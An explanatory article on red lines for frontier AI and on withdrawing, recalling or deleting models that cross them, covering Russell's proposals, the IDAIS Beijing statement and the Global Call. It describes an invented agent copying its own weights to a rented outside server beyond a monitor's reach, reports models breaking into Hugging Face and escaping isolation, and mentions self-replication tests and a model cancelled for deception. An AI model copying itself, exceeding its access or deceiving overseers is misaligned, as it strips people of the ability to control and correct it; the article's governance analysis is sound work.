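# Red lines for frontier AI and the withdrawal of models that cross them

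## What a red line is and what discontinuing a model means

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on what an AI system may do, what it may be able to do, or what people may use it for, and it holds regardless of the benefit of crossing it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments that began in September 2025, describes uses and behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to arms control, where the rules prohibit chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines outright instead of managing their risks.

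Unlike a weapons treaty, which binds states, a red line for AI may concern an act that no person chose. Many proposals therefore apply a consequence to the model itself, which is taken out of use. The general term for this is discontinuation, which covers anything from an hour's pause to permanent deletion.

### Models, weights and copies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though definitions differ in detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts models and systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Under either definition the frontier moves, so a model can stop qualifying without changing.

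A model is a computer program whose outputs depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading the weights onto computer chips and computing an output from an input. Many copies can run from the same set of weights on many machines. "The model" can therefore refer to the file that stores the weights or to the running copies, and stopping a copy leaves the file intact.

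Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. The weights of a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. Anyone can download and run an open-weights model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall all the copies after such a release. Some models are closed to outside users entirely, and Bengio and colleagues give Google's Flamingo as an example. A developer can still use such a model for its own research, and a ban on selling it would not prevent that.

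### Four kinds of line

A red line on human use forbids people to use AI for some purpose. The World Economic Forum article *AI red lines*, written by members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, gives the example of the EU AI Act. The Act, the European Union's main law on AI, restricts how people may use AI in video surveillance. Someone who breaks such a rule is an ordinary offender and usually faces a penalty afterwards.

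A behavioural red line forbids an act by the system itself, such as copying itself or breaking into a computer, even when the act would help with a legitimate request. In the World Economic Forum article, for example, an AI agent (a system that uses tools and takes actions towards a goal with little supervision) must not spy through webcams to fulfil such a request. The contributors would rely partly on design requirements before release. They say a good line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but concede that some of their own candidates fall short. What counts as advice on a weapon of mass destruction, for instance, depends on what the person asking already knows.

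A capability threshold concerns what a model can do in tests, whether or not it has done it elsewhere. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has one for cyberattack. Above a "critical" level of ability, the company's policy, as quoted by the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaigners, is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A capability threshold usually allows development to resume once the safeguards are ready, whereas a red line in the strict sense has no condition that lifts it.

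A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Other industries have set specific numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

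Frontier AI developers generally use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They do this because risk is hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but find estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend setting capability thresholds by choosing an acceptable level of risk, tracing how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm, and finding the level of ability at which the risk would become too great.

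The wording of red lines tends to be loose. Jackson and colleagues cite "meaningful uplift", a phrase developers use for the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon. An enforcer can't tell from the phrase how much help is too much. California's law SB 53 is more exact about severity, defining catastrophic risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it gives no number for likelihood.

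Some laws also refer to the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Koessler and colleagues would use such a figure only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

### The ladder of discontinuation

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams argue that developers should be able to restrict a model quickly and in steps. They list twenty measures, from blocking a single user to destroying the data and equipment behind a model. The main steps, roughly from the mildest to the most drastic, are these:

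| Measure | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one running copy | One process | Every other copy, and the weights |
| Restricting a function | One ability or tool, such as web browsing | The rest of the service |
| Suspending access | Use by some or all customers, for a time | The developer's own use |
| Withdrawing the model | Its availability to users | The weights, and any copies that others hold |
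| Recalling copies | Use of copies in other hands, where anyone can reach them | The developer's original |
| Deleting the weights | Any later run from the deleted file | The data and methods for training another model |
| Halting development of successors | Training of the next model | Existing models, unless another measure covers them |

A developer can also restrict a model without fully discontinuing it, for example by capping the number of requests per hour or limiting access to approved customers such as emergency services.

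*Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims to get back, take out of service or disable systems that organisations already have. For a hosted model the two are almost the same, because the developer runs the model on its own machines and can cut off every user. For open weights they are completely different, because the developer can take down its download page in a minute but the copies on other people's disks will keep working.

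The last two steps, deletion and a halt to development, differ from the rest. Deleting a model's weights is irreversible and destroys evidence that investigators may need to find out why the model behaved as it did. A halt to development applies to future models. Without one, a company could withdraw a faulty model and go on training the next by the same methods, with the same fault, but a halt alone leaves current models on sale.

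### Three senses of "automatic"

An automatic trigger is a rule under which a defined breach leads to discontinuation without a new decision on whether to act. People use "automatic" for three different arrangements.

In the most literal sense of discontinuing a model, software stops it automatically when a monitor detects a preset condition. The monitor's designers choose that condition in advance, so nobody deliberates at the moment of the stop. The World Economic Forum article calls for such shut-down protocols, and O'Brien and colleagues point to precedents in nuclear reactors, financial markets and lifts. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where failures unfold quickly, or where a company might otherwise go back on a commitment, but they also want manual controls for dangers that the monitor misses.

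"Automatic" can also describe a legal duty to stop once someone has established a breach. People still do the stopping, but the law gives them no choice about whether to act. The closest existing provision is *Article 20* in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". This leaves much of the decision to the provider, because a repair may be enough. The duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other.

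In the remaining sense, the model stops at a deadline, either a fixed date or a fixed time after an incident, unless someone clears it to continue. Whoever wants the model running therefore has to make the case for it. O'Brien and colleagues list a similar measure, a moratorium under which a model that is already off stays off until an independent review approves its return.

Unlike all of these, a discretionary order requires a person or authority to judge the case first, and they may decide to do nothing. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would likewise let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with the weights preserved, after finding that a serious incident had occurred.

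### An invented case

Suppose a developer sells a hosted model and also uses it in-house as an agent that maintains the company's computers. One night the agent is assigned to move files off a machine due for repair, and it has permission to rent storage from an outside cloud company. The files include its own weights. It copies them to a rented server, installs the program that runs them, and starts it. By morning a second copy of the model is running outside the company, while thousands of customers use the original as usual.

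Whether the agent has crossed a red line depends on the wording. One candidate line in the World Economic Forum article, which does not call for it to become law, is that an AI system must not copy itself autonomously. The agent did that, unless its permission to move files and rent storage makes the act less than autonomous. In their 2024 Beijing statement, the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) wrote that no AI system "should be able to" copy or improve itself unless people expressly agree and help. Read literally, that limits what a system is capable of doing, so the model crossed the line when it became able to make the copy unaided, before the night in question.

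Suppose the company has a software trigger, a monitor on outgoing traffic that detects the transfer of a very large file and shuts down the agent within seconds. If the transfer has already finished, the outside copy keeps running, because the monitor has no control over another company's server. The engineers also have to decide beforehand whether the monitor stops only that agent or the whole model. Stopping only the agent leaves customers using a model that has just copied itself to an outside server, but if the monitor stops the whole model, an ordinary backup could set it off and cut off every customer.

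A legal duty to stop triggers no action on the night of the transfer. An engineer finds the transfer in the morning, and the company's lawyers ask whether the agent's permissions amounted to approval. The company has a commercial reason to conclude that they did if it decides whether a breach occurred, while a regulator could decide only after learning of the transfer. Even when the breach is beyond dispute, the law must specify whether the duty covers only the agent or also the service customers pay for, and who must deal with the copy on the rented server.

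A deadline requires less proof than the legal duty. If a reviewer has not cleared the model within, say, 72 hours of a report of the transfer, the company must switch it off. Doubt therefore favours shutdown, whereas under the legal duty it favoured keeping the model running. The outcome depends heavily on the reviewer. A company employee might clear the model within an hour, and an understaffed agency might miss the deadline even when the transfer was a harmless backup. The outside copy could also make more copies during the 72 hours.

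An official with discretion could order any of these stops, or none, on the same facts. A proposal to discontinue models that cross red lines therefore needs to specify what counts as a breach, who establishes that one has occurred, who decides how to respond, and which copies or functions must stop.

### Five views

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who testified to the U.S. Senate in 2023, argues that a model should leave the market at once after a forbidden act. Campaigners for international red lines want governments to agree on common prohibitions, so that a developer cannot escape them by moving to another country. Others would rely on the developers, whose published safety frameworks state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Supporters of graduated government powers want a public authority to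 choose from a full range of measures, from mild to severe, according to the danger. Opponents of hard thresholds answer that an early line can block useful work and that a line concrete enough to enforce may miss the real danger. Researchers raised both objections in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

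## The case for immediate withdrawal after a forbidden act

On the strictest of the five views, a forbidden act is reason enough to take a system out of use, whatever good the system does. Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of this view, but privacy campaigners proposed a duty to switch off AI systems before he did.

### The termination obligation of 2018

In October 2018, The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, announced the twelve principles of its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) at a conference of data protection commissioners in Brussels. Under the last principle, the institution that set up an AI system has "an affirmative obligation to terminate the system" once human control "is no longer possible". The coalition called this "the ultimate statement of accountability" in an explanatory memorandum. The principle rests on the presumption that people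 remain in control of what they build, so a system beyond control should not keep running.

The duty to terminate a system applies only after its operators have lost control of it. The system can do a great deal of harm before then, and operators who have lost control may also be unable to shut it down. An earlier draft, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), required an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control", which would have meant acting on a forecast. The adopted text also does not say who decides whether control has been lost, so an institution that wants to keep its system running can insist that it is still in control.

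Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, connect the obligation to ordinary product bans. Both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes the guidelines. They argue that an impact assessment has real consequences only if it can end in a "no go". They cite two American precedents. The consumer safety regulator banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, and the Food and Drug Administration banned powdered gloves. Those bans removed a whole type of product from sale. A rule that responds to one AI system's act is narrower, because rival systems of the same design stay on the market until they commit the same act.

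### Russell's two rules

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a U.S. Senate subcommittee in July 2023, adopts the termination obligation but changes when it applies. It proposes two rules that are easy to confuse.

Russell argues that a system that shows unacceptable behaviour should be removed from the market immediately, and that its provider might also pay a fine. His main examples are self-replication and breaking into other computers. He adds defamation of real people and guidance on biological or chemical weapons, and suggests a further rule against revealing secrets accidentally included in the training data. Days earlier, leading AI companies had made voluntary commitments on several of these behaviours, but promised only to "give significant attention" to them.

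The other rule requires providers to build in a "demonstrably effective mechanism" for shutting down a running system, along with any copies and any "derived active artefacts" it has created. A derived artefact might be a program that the model wrote and started on another machine, where it would keep running after the model stopped. The provider must use the mechanism when it detects certain conditions, such as self-replication. Unlike loss of control, which is a judgement that people can argue about for weeks, self-replication is an event that a monitor can look for, and it may happen while the operators can still shut the system down.

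The difference between the two rules mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model for internal use only. Only the shutdown duty would have applied to that model. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the market rule would have applied to it because it had been released.

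Russell's later statements are stricter. In September 2023, he put the fine at 10% of the developer's annual revenue, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*. The next month, he joined Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other scientists in calling for clear red lines that "mandate immediate termination" of a system and all its copies (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, extended this to open-source systems. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down, though a user who can edit the files could presumably remove that code.

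None of these proposals sets terms for returning a withdrawn model to use. A developer might retrain the model in a week and offer it again under the same name, and a regulator would need some way to decide whether it was still the model that broke the rule.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Russell does not claim that obeying these rules makes a system safe. He told the senators that nobody can yet write a criterion that would exclude exactly the systems that threaten humanity. AI also has no approved design with reasonably guaranteed safety, whereas standard nuclear plants do. But regulators can list some acts that no safe system would commit, so avoiding those acts is necessary for safety, though not sufficient. A chatbot that never copies itself could still manipulate millions of users, another risk he describes.

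In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) gave a further reason for starting with a short list. "Safe" is too general a word to define, because its meaning varies with context and culture and the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is fuzzy, but some acts are clearly unsafe despite this. He also wanted lines that politicians could defend against heavy lobbying, and ideally lines precise enough for software to detect a breach.

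Withdrawal is the second safeguard in this scheme. The first applies before release, when the provider must show that its system will not cross the lines, just as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants must show that their products meet set criteria. "If that's not possible, so be it," Russell wrote. He took the same position in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier development to give safety work more time. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Guardian* article, Russell replied that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed every test, even if that takes more than a year.

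The burden of proof matters more for AI than for most products because even developers do not understand how their models work inside. If the provider must prove safety, a model that nobody can show to be safe or dangerous stays off the market, whereas it could be released if a regulator had to prove danger. The provider can also investigate far more cheaply than an agency can, because it has the weights, the training records and the engineers.

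### Whether bans would drive safety research

Russell expects the rule to change what developers work on. If a company can lose its product over unpredictable behaviour, it has a reason to pay for research into predictable and controllable systems. Taylor reported Russell's 2023 remark that the 10% fine "puts the existential risk on the company".

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, half of it from one model. If that model crosses a red line, the company is fined $1 billion and loses $5 billion in sales while the model is withdrawn for a year, for a total cost of $6 billion. Research that lowers the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 5% would save the company an expected $300 million a year (5% of $6 billion), compared with $50 million if the fine were the only penalty. Most of the financial incentive to do the research therefore comes from the withdrawal. Both savings would halve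 if regulators discovered only half of all breaches.

The rule would also bind competitors. Fortune (2026) quoted Russell's belief that the head of every main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because rivals would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. A common rule removes that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same government.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, a company in the example that discovers its own breach has a $6 billion reason not to report it, and some reason not to look for breaches at all. Russell's proposal for a violation detector that the developer cannot remove partly addresses this. Second, a company may choose the cheapest way of avoiding a listed act, such as a filter on the model's output, and learn nothing about controlling the model. The World Economic Forum council to which Russell belonged saw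 this problem and wanted red lines that require more than simple filters, including monitoring of the whole system and rigorous testing.

The evidence that bans would have this effect on AI is mostly analogy with aviation and nuclear power. Companies can also act without such a law. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Russell commented, "I think it's about time". One cancelled release is weak evidence of what OpenAI or its rivals would do regularly, especially with a model that already has paying customers.

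### Nine candidate lines

In 2025 Russell and eight other members of the World Economic Forum council set out what a behavioural red line should look like. They named three desirable properties:

- **Clarity:** the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- **Obvious unacceptability:** a violation does severe harm and clearly conflicts with what society accepts.
- **Universality:** the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times.

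The council then listed nine candidates and gave specific reasons why three fall short: defamation, discrimination and advice on weapons of mass destruction. In the table, "council" marks a verdict that follows from the council's remarks. The author reached all the other verdicts by applying the council's definitions.

| An AI system must not... | Clear? | Obviously unacceptable? | Universal? |
|---|---|---|---|
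| Copy itself autonomously | Partly: copying is observable, but "autonomously" is open to dispute | Mostly: a harmless backup could qualify | Yes |
| Break into computer systems | Mostly: it depends on who gave permission | Yes | Mostly: states exempt their own spies |
| Advise on weapons of mass destruction | No (council): it depends on the user's intent and knowledge | Yes | Mostly: some states have lawful nuclear programmes |
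| Physically attack people | Mostly: an accident may look like an attack | Yes | Partly: the line allows a possible military exception |
| Impersonate a human | Mostly: disclosure is easy to check | Partly: fraud is severe, role-play is not | Partly: fiction and games need exceptions |
| Defame real people | No (council): the law has grey areas | Partly: the damage may be slight | No (council): definitions differ by country |
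| Carry out unauthorised surveillance | Partly: "improper" needs a judgement | Mostly: severity varies | No: surveillance laws differ |
| Disclose private information | Partly: consent may be unclear | Partly: many leaks are trivial | No: privacy laws differ |
| Discriminate | No: "inappropriate bias" has no agreed measure | Partly: severity varies | No (council): protected groups differ |

The case for immediate withdrawal is strongest for breaking into computers, because most countries already treat it as a crime and the system's owner can usually say whether anyone had permission. The case is nearly as strong for self-replication, provided that the rule defines what permission covers. Russell also put these two acts first in his testimony.

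The case for immediate withdrawal is much weaker for defamation, although Russell called for removal from the market there too. In his own examples, ChatGPT had falsely named an American law professor as a sexual harasser and an Australian mayor as a convicted briber. Under his rule, OpenAI would have had to withdraw ChatGPT in spring 2023 over statements that courts normally deal with through damages and corrections. Immediate withdrawal is easier to justify for a list of two or three acts than for all nine.

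### The objection that no model could comply

Developers can reply that no present language model could meet such a standard, because nobody can inspect a model's weights and prove that it will never do a particular thing. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this reply, as does *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), which reports self-replication in tests of two widely used models.

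Russell accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion that the standard should be relaxed. In a July 2024 talk quoted by Chambers (2024) in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, he said of current systems, "I don't know how you stop these things from misbehaving." But in his opening statement to the Senate, transcribed in *AI Regulation*, he anticipated the plea that language models have no notion of truth and are only trying to help, and said, "This is no excuse."

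Russell gave a fuller answer in a 2024 talk, through a parable. Imagine that early aviation had ignored the Wright brothers' machine and bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. The aviation regulator refuses to certify the birds because they eat the passengers or drop them in the sea. The breeders complain that nobody could meet such a standard. But they created the difficulty by choosing to breed birds, and the public has no duty to lower its standard for them. AI companies likewise chose a technology about which they can't make high-confidence statements. *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* reports Russell's suggestion, at the launch of the call, that companies could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at every relevant task.

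This argument is sound about who should bear the burden of uncertainty. A drug regulator does not approve an untested compound because its maker finds testing too hard. The parable is less convincing about the alternative, because its listeners know that aeroplanes work, while general-purpose AI has no proven equivalent. Russell prefers a machine that is uncertain what people want and therefore defers to them, but he conceded in the same talk that it was "still some distance away" from replacing ChatGPT. He also described a more limited system that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical argument. He thought it would be valuable and fairly easy to prove safe, but it would not do most of what people now use chatbots for. Requiring proof before release would therefore ban general-purpose language models for an unknown period. That may be justified if the danger is as great as Russell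 believes, but supporters would then have to weigh the danger against the benefits people would lose, rather than only say that developers have "no excuse".

The strength of proof required also matters. Russell asked for "proofs" in December 2023, but in 2024 he spoke of "high confidence statements". Aviation uses the weaker standard, tolerating a very small rate of catastrophic failure. A developer might meet that standard by running the model inside a secure enclosure and proving properties of the enclosure, which is ordinary software. But isolation can fail, as it did in 2026 when OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet.

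The objection is weaker against the withdrawal rule alone. Under that rule, a developer can release a model without proving anything first, and must withdraw it only if it commits a listed act. Developers could meet this standard for break-ins, though with difficulty, but a model with millions of users would probably defame someone within days.

### Chips that refuse unproved software

The case for immediate withdrawal assumes that a government can find and fine the provider. Russell told the Senate that people with bad intentions would ignore the rules, and that policing the spread of software seems "essentially impossible". Chips are easier to control because only a few manufacturers make the most advanced ones, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He therefore proposed moving from machines that run any software not known to be malicious to machines that run only software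 known to be safe.

The first version could rely on digital signatures. A chip would run a program only if an authorised producer had signed it, much as web browsers already check signatures. Someone would have to decide which producers to authorise, and a signature identifies the producer without showing what the program does.

Russell's long-term version avoids the licensing body by using proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997. The producer attaches a formal proof that the program follows a stated rule, for example that it never reads memory belonging to another program. The receiving machine checks the proof against the code and does not run the program if any step fails. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and the check does not depend on trusting the producer. If someone alters the program so that it breaks the rule, the old proof no longer passes.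 To speed up the move to type B machines, software companies could release new versions that run only on them.

In November 2026, Russell warned that open-weights models could become a severe security threat within a year, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He still favors a hardware safeguard, and suggested building an unremovable security lock into chips during production.

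The proposal runs into the same difficulty as the demand for proof before release. A rule about memory can be stated exactly in mathematics, but nobody has stated "never helps to build a biological weapon" in that form, and a chip running a language model performs a long series of multiplications, whatever the model's answers mean. Until researchers can write the red lines as properties of code and prove that a useful model has them, a strict type B machine would refuse to run any general-purpose model, good or bad. A signature lock could arrive much sooner, but it would not affect chips already sold, and it would let whoever issues the signatures decide which AI systems people may run.

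## The case for red lines set by international agreement

A government can order a developer on its own territory to switch off a model, but it cannot do the same to a developer abroad, whose hosted model may still be available online. Supporters of international red lines argue that states have to set the lines together, because a ban in one country may only move the dangerous work to another.

If an AI agent copied itself to a rented server in another country, the developer's home government could shut down the original but would have no authority over the copy. The other country might have no law against a model copying itself, in which case its police would have no grounds to seize the server. An international agreement prohibiting such copying would oblige both governments to act.

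In Russell's view, competition keeps companies from slowing down alone. It also affects governments, because one that sets strict limits alone may lose its AI industry to a country with laxer rules. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, warns of a "race to the bottom".

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* adds that prohibitions should be easier for states to agree on than other rules, since even rivals want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders. This argument is more convincing for some lines than for others. Every government would lose from an engineered pandemic, but a government that spies on its rivals' computers may want a model that is good at breaking into them.

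### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines, which they published as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- A system should not have the ability to copy or improve itself unless people expressly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as improvement.
- A system should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
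- A system should not make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- A system should not have the ability to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- A system should not have the ability to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

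The lines on cyberattack and deception, like the one on copying, limit what a model is able to do, so a test could reveal a breach before anyone came to harm. The deception line also protects the others, because regulators would rely on tests to find out whether a model had crossed a line, and those tests would be useless if the model could reliably deceive the testers.

The line on power is the hardest to apply, because "unduly" gives a regulator very little guidance. The article on the OECD's website suggests asking instead whether an action leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. That is easier to test, but an agent that installs faster software at its employer's request also becomes more capable, so the definition would need exceptions.

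Under the scientists' enforcement plan, developers would first register models and training runs above a set amount of computation or level of ability, so that each government knew which advanced systems were in its territory and could restrict dangerous ones. National regulators would then adopt requirements that matched a global standard. International auditors would check each country's rules, and only countries whose rules met the standard would have access to global markets.

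These auditors would examine governments rather than models. The American aviation regulator similarly assesses how well foreign authorities supervise their airlines. If an authority fails, its country's airlines cannot add new flights to the United States, however safe an individual airline is. An AI developer that sells worldwide would therefore want its government to pass adequate rules. The threat would matter much less to a developer that earns most of its money at home, and it would not deter work on a military model that nobody sells. Border controls also can't keep out open weights that people download for free.

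The IDAIS Beijing statement is milder than the October 2023 call by Russell and others in that it does not require the immediate termination of systems that cross the lines. It makes developers responsible for showing beforehand that their systems will not cross them, and gives governments unspecified "levers" over the distribution and operation of dangerous models.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

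The Beijing scientists set no date, but in September 2025 the *Global Call* asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai has signed as an organisation.

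The campaigners do not endorse any particular line, and want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. They offer ten examples, and for some of them they name an agreement or statement that already points the same way:

| Subject | Kind | What the line would forbid | Support named with the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Use | Leaving launch decisions to AI | US–Chinese agreement |
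| Autonomous weapons | Use | Killing people without meaningful human control | None |
| Mass surveillance | Use | Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation, adopted by 193 states |
| Impersonation | Use | Deceiving users into believing that an AI is human | None |
| Children's safety | Use | Generating abuse images, or hidden and manipulative contact with minors | None |
| Mass persuasion | Use | Manipulating whole populations with systems more persuasive than human experts | None |
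| Cyberattack | Behaviour | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying systems that help to develop them | Biological and chemical weapons conventions |
| Self-replication | Behaviour | Developing or deploying systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without authorisation | Consensus of Chinese and US scientists |
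| Termination | Behaviour | Developing systems that people cannot stop at once after losing control | *Universal Guidelines* of 2018 |

Most of the limits states have agreed on concern what people may do with AI. Support for red lines on self-replication and termination comes from scientists and civil society. Weapons of mass destruction are the exception, because conventions on them already bind states, though the drafters did not have AI models in mind.

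Enforcement would have three layers. A treaty would set common rules. National governments would write those rules into law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would develop standard audits and independently check any company's systems. The campaigners think the existing network of national AI safety institutes could do part of this work.

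### What would happen to a model that crossed a line

None of the three layers includes a rule about what happens to the model itself. A national regulator could fine the developer heavily while the model stayed on sale. If the regulator revoked the licence instead, the developer would presumably have to withdraw the model, but the campaigners do not say so. They also leave open who would deal with copies in other countries, whether the developer could keep using the model in-house, and what evidence would allow the model to return. The termination line forbids building a system that nobody can stop, but it does not require anyone to stop a system that has broken another line.

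The campaign's organisers know about this gap, and how to respond to a breach is one of the research problems they want help with. They have considered responses ranging from taxes to the severe measures in some draft treaties.

Diplomats often agree on a prohibition before they agree on what happens when someone breaks it. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they did not adopt its full procedure for non-compliance until 1992. That delay was tolerable because the chemicals do their damage over decades. A model that copies itself can be beyond control by the next morning, so a treaty on self-replication would need to include a shutdown rule from the start.

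The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a closed meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries at the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference that met in London in December 2025. The experts discussed a stop-gap that would automatically tighten restrictions when a model reached a set level of ability, and might signal that development should slow or stop. Nobody defined the levels, and some participants objected that any threshold would look arbitrary because AI already helps to improve AI and does so gradually.

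Another proposal from the meeting would have governments set acceptable levels of risk and license independent certifiers to test models against them. A developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. This proposal comes closest to a rule for withdrawal, although a regulator would still have to decide whether losing the licence meant switching off models already in use.

### Diplomacy up to December 2026

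The campaigners had suggested steps for meeting their deadline. States could endorse a first set of lines at India's AI summit in February 2026, and the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance could list clear and verifiable lines in July. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers would open the way to negotiations on a binding treaty, so even if the plan had succeeded, those talks would only have been starting.

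In preparation, the campaigners held six workshops in five countries within six months and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six dangers came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This suggests that people broadly share the same worries, though those who accept an invitation to discuss red lines are likely to favour them. It is also much easier to agree on a danger than on a limit. Participants at the Athens Roundtable broadly preferred small steps to waiting for an ambitious treaty. These steps included conditions in government contracts and model laws that countries could adapt.

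The official meetings achieved less. In their account of progress, the campaigners mention their own workshop at the India summit but no endorsement of red lines by states. After the summit, the rights organisation Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was "drifting into a void", and it repeated the warning in *Drawing the Line* (2026). The French-hosted G7 summit dealt with child safety, sharing information about incidents, and infrastructure, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

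Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made "red lines" one of his four priorities. He applied the phrase to human rights and to human decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, and did not mention models that copy themselves. He asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" under the separate heading of safety.

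CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that civil-society groups wanted the chairs' summary to include outright prohibitions, such as bans on mass surveillance and on AI that adds to chemical or biological threats. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging agreement that the chairs found instead, none of which is a red line: AI's promise for development, the divide between rich and poor countries, human rights and child protection, and the need to cooperate.

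*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars' study of the national statements, found no shared principles of governance either. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. The scholars thought access to the technology was the theme on which states might make commitments.

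Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that leaders at the General Assembly in September pressed for safeguards while President Trump promoted "Super Intelligence". Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a candidate to succeed Guterres wanted governments to regulate AI the way they regulate nuclear weapons.

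France followed on 9 November with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, which helps run the *Global Call*, said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails:

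- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
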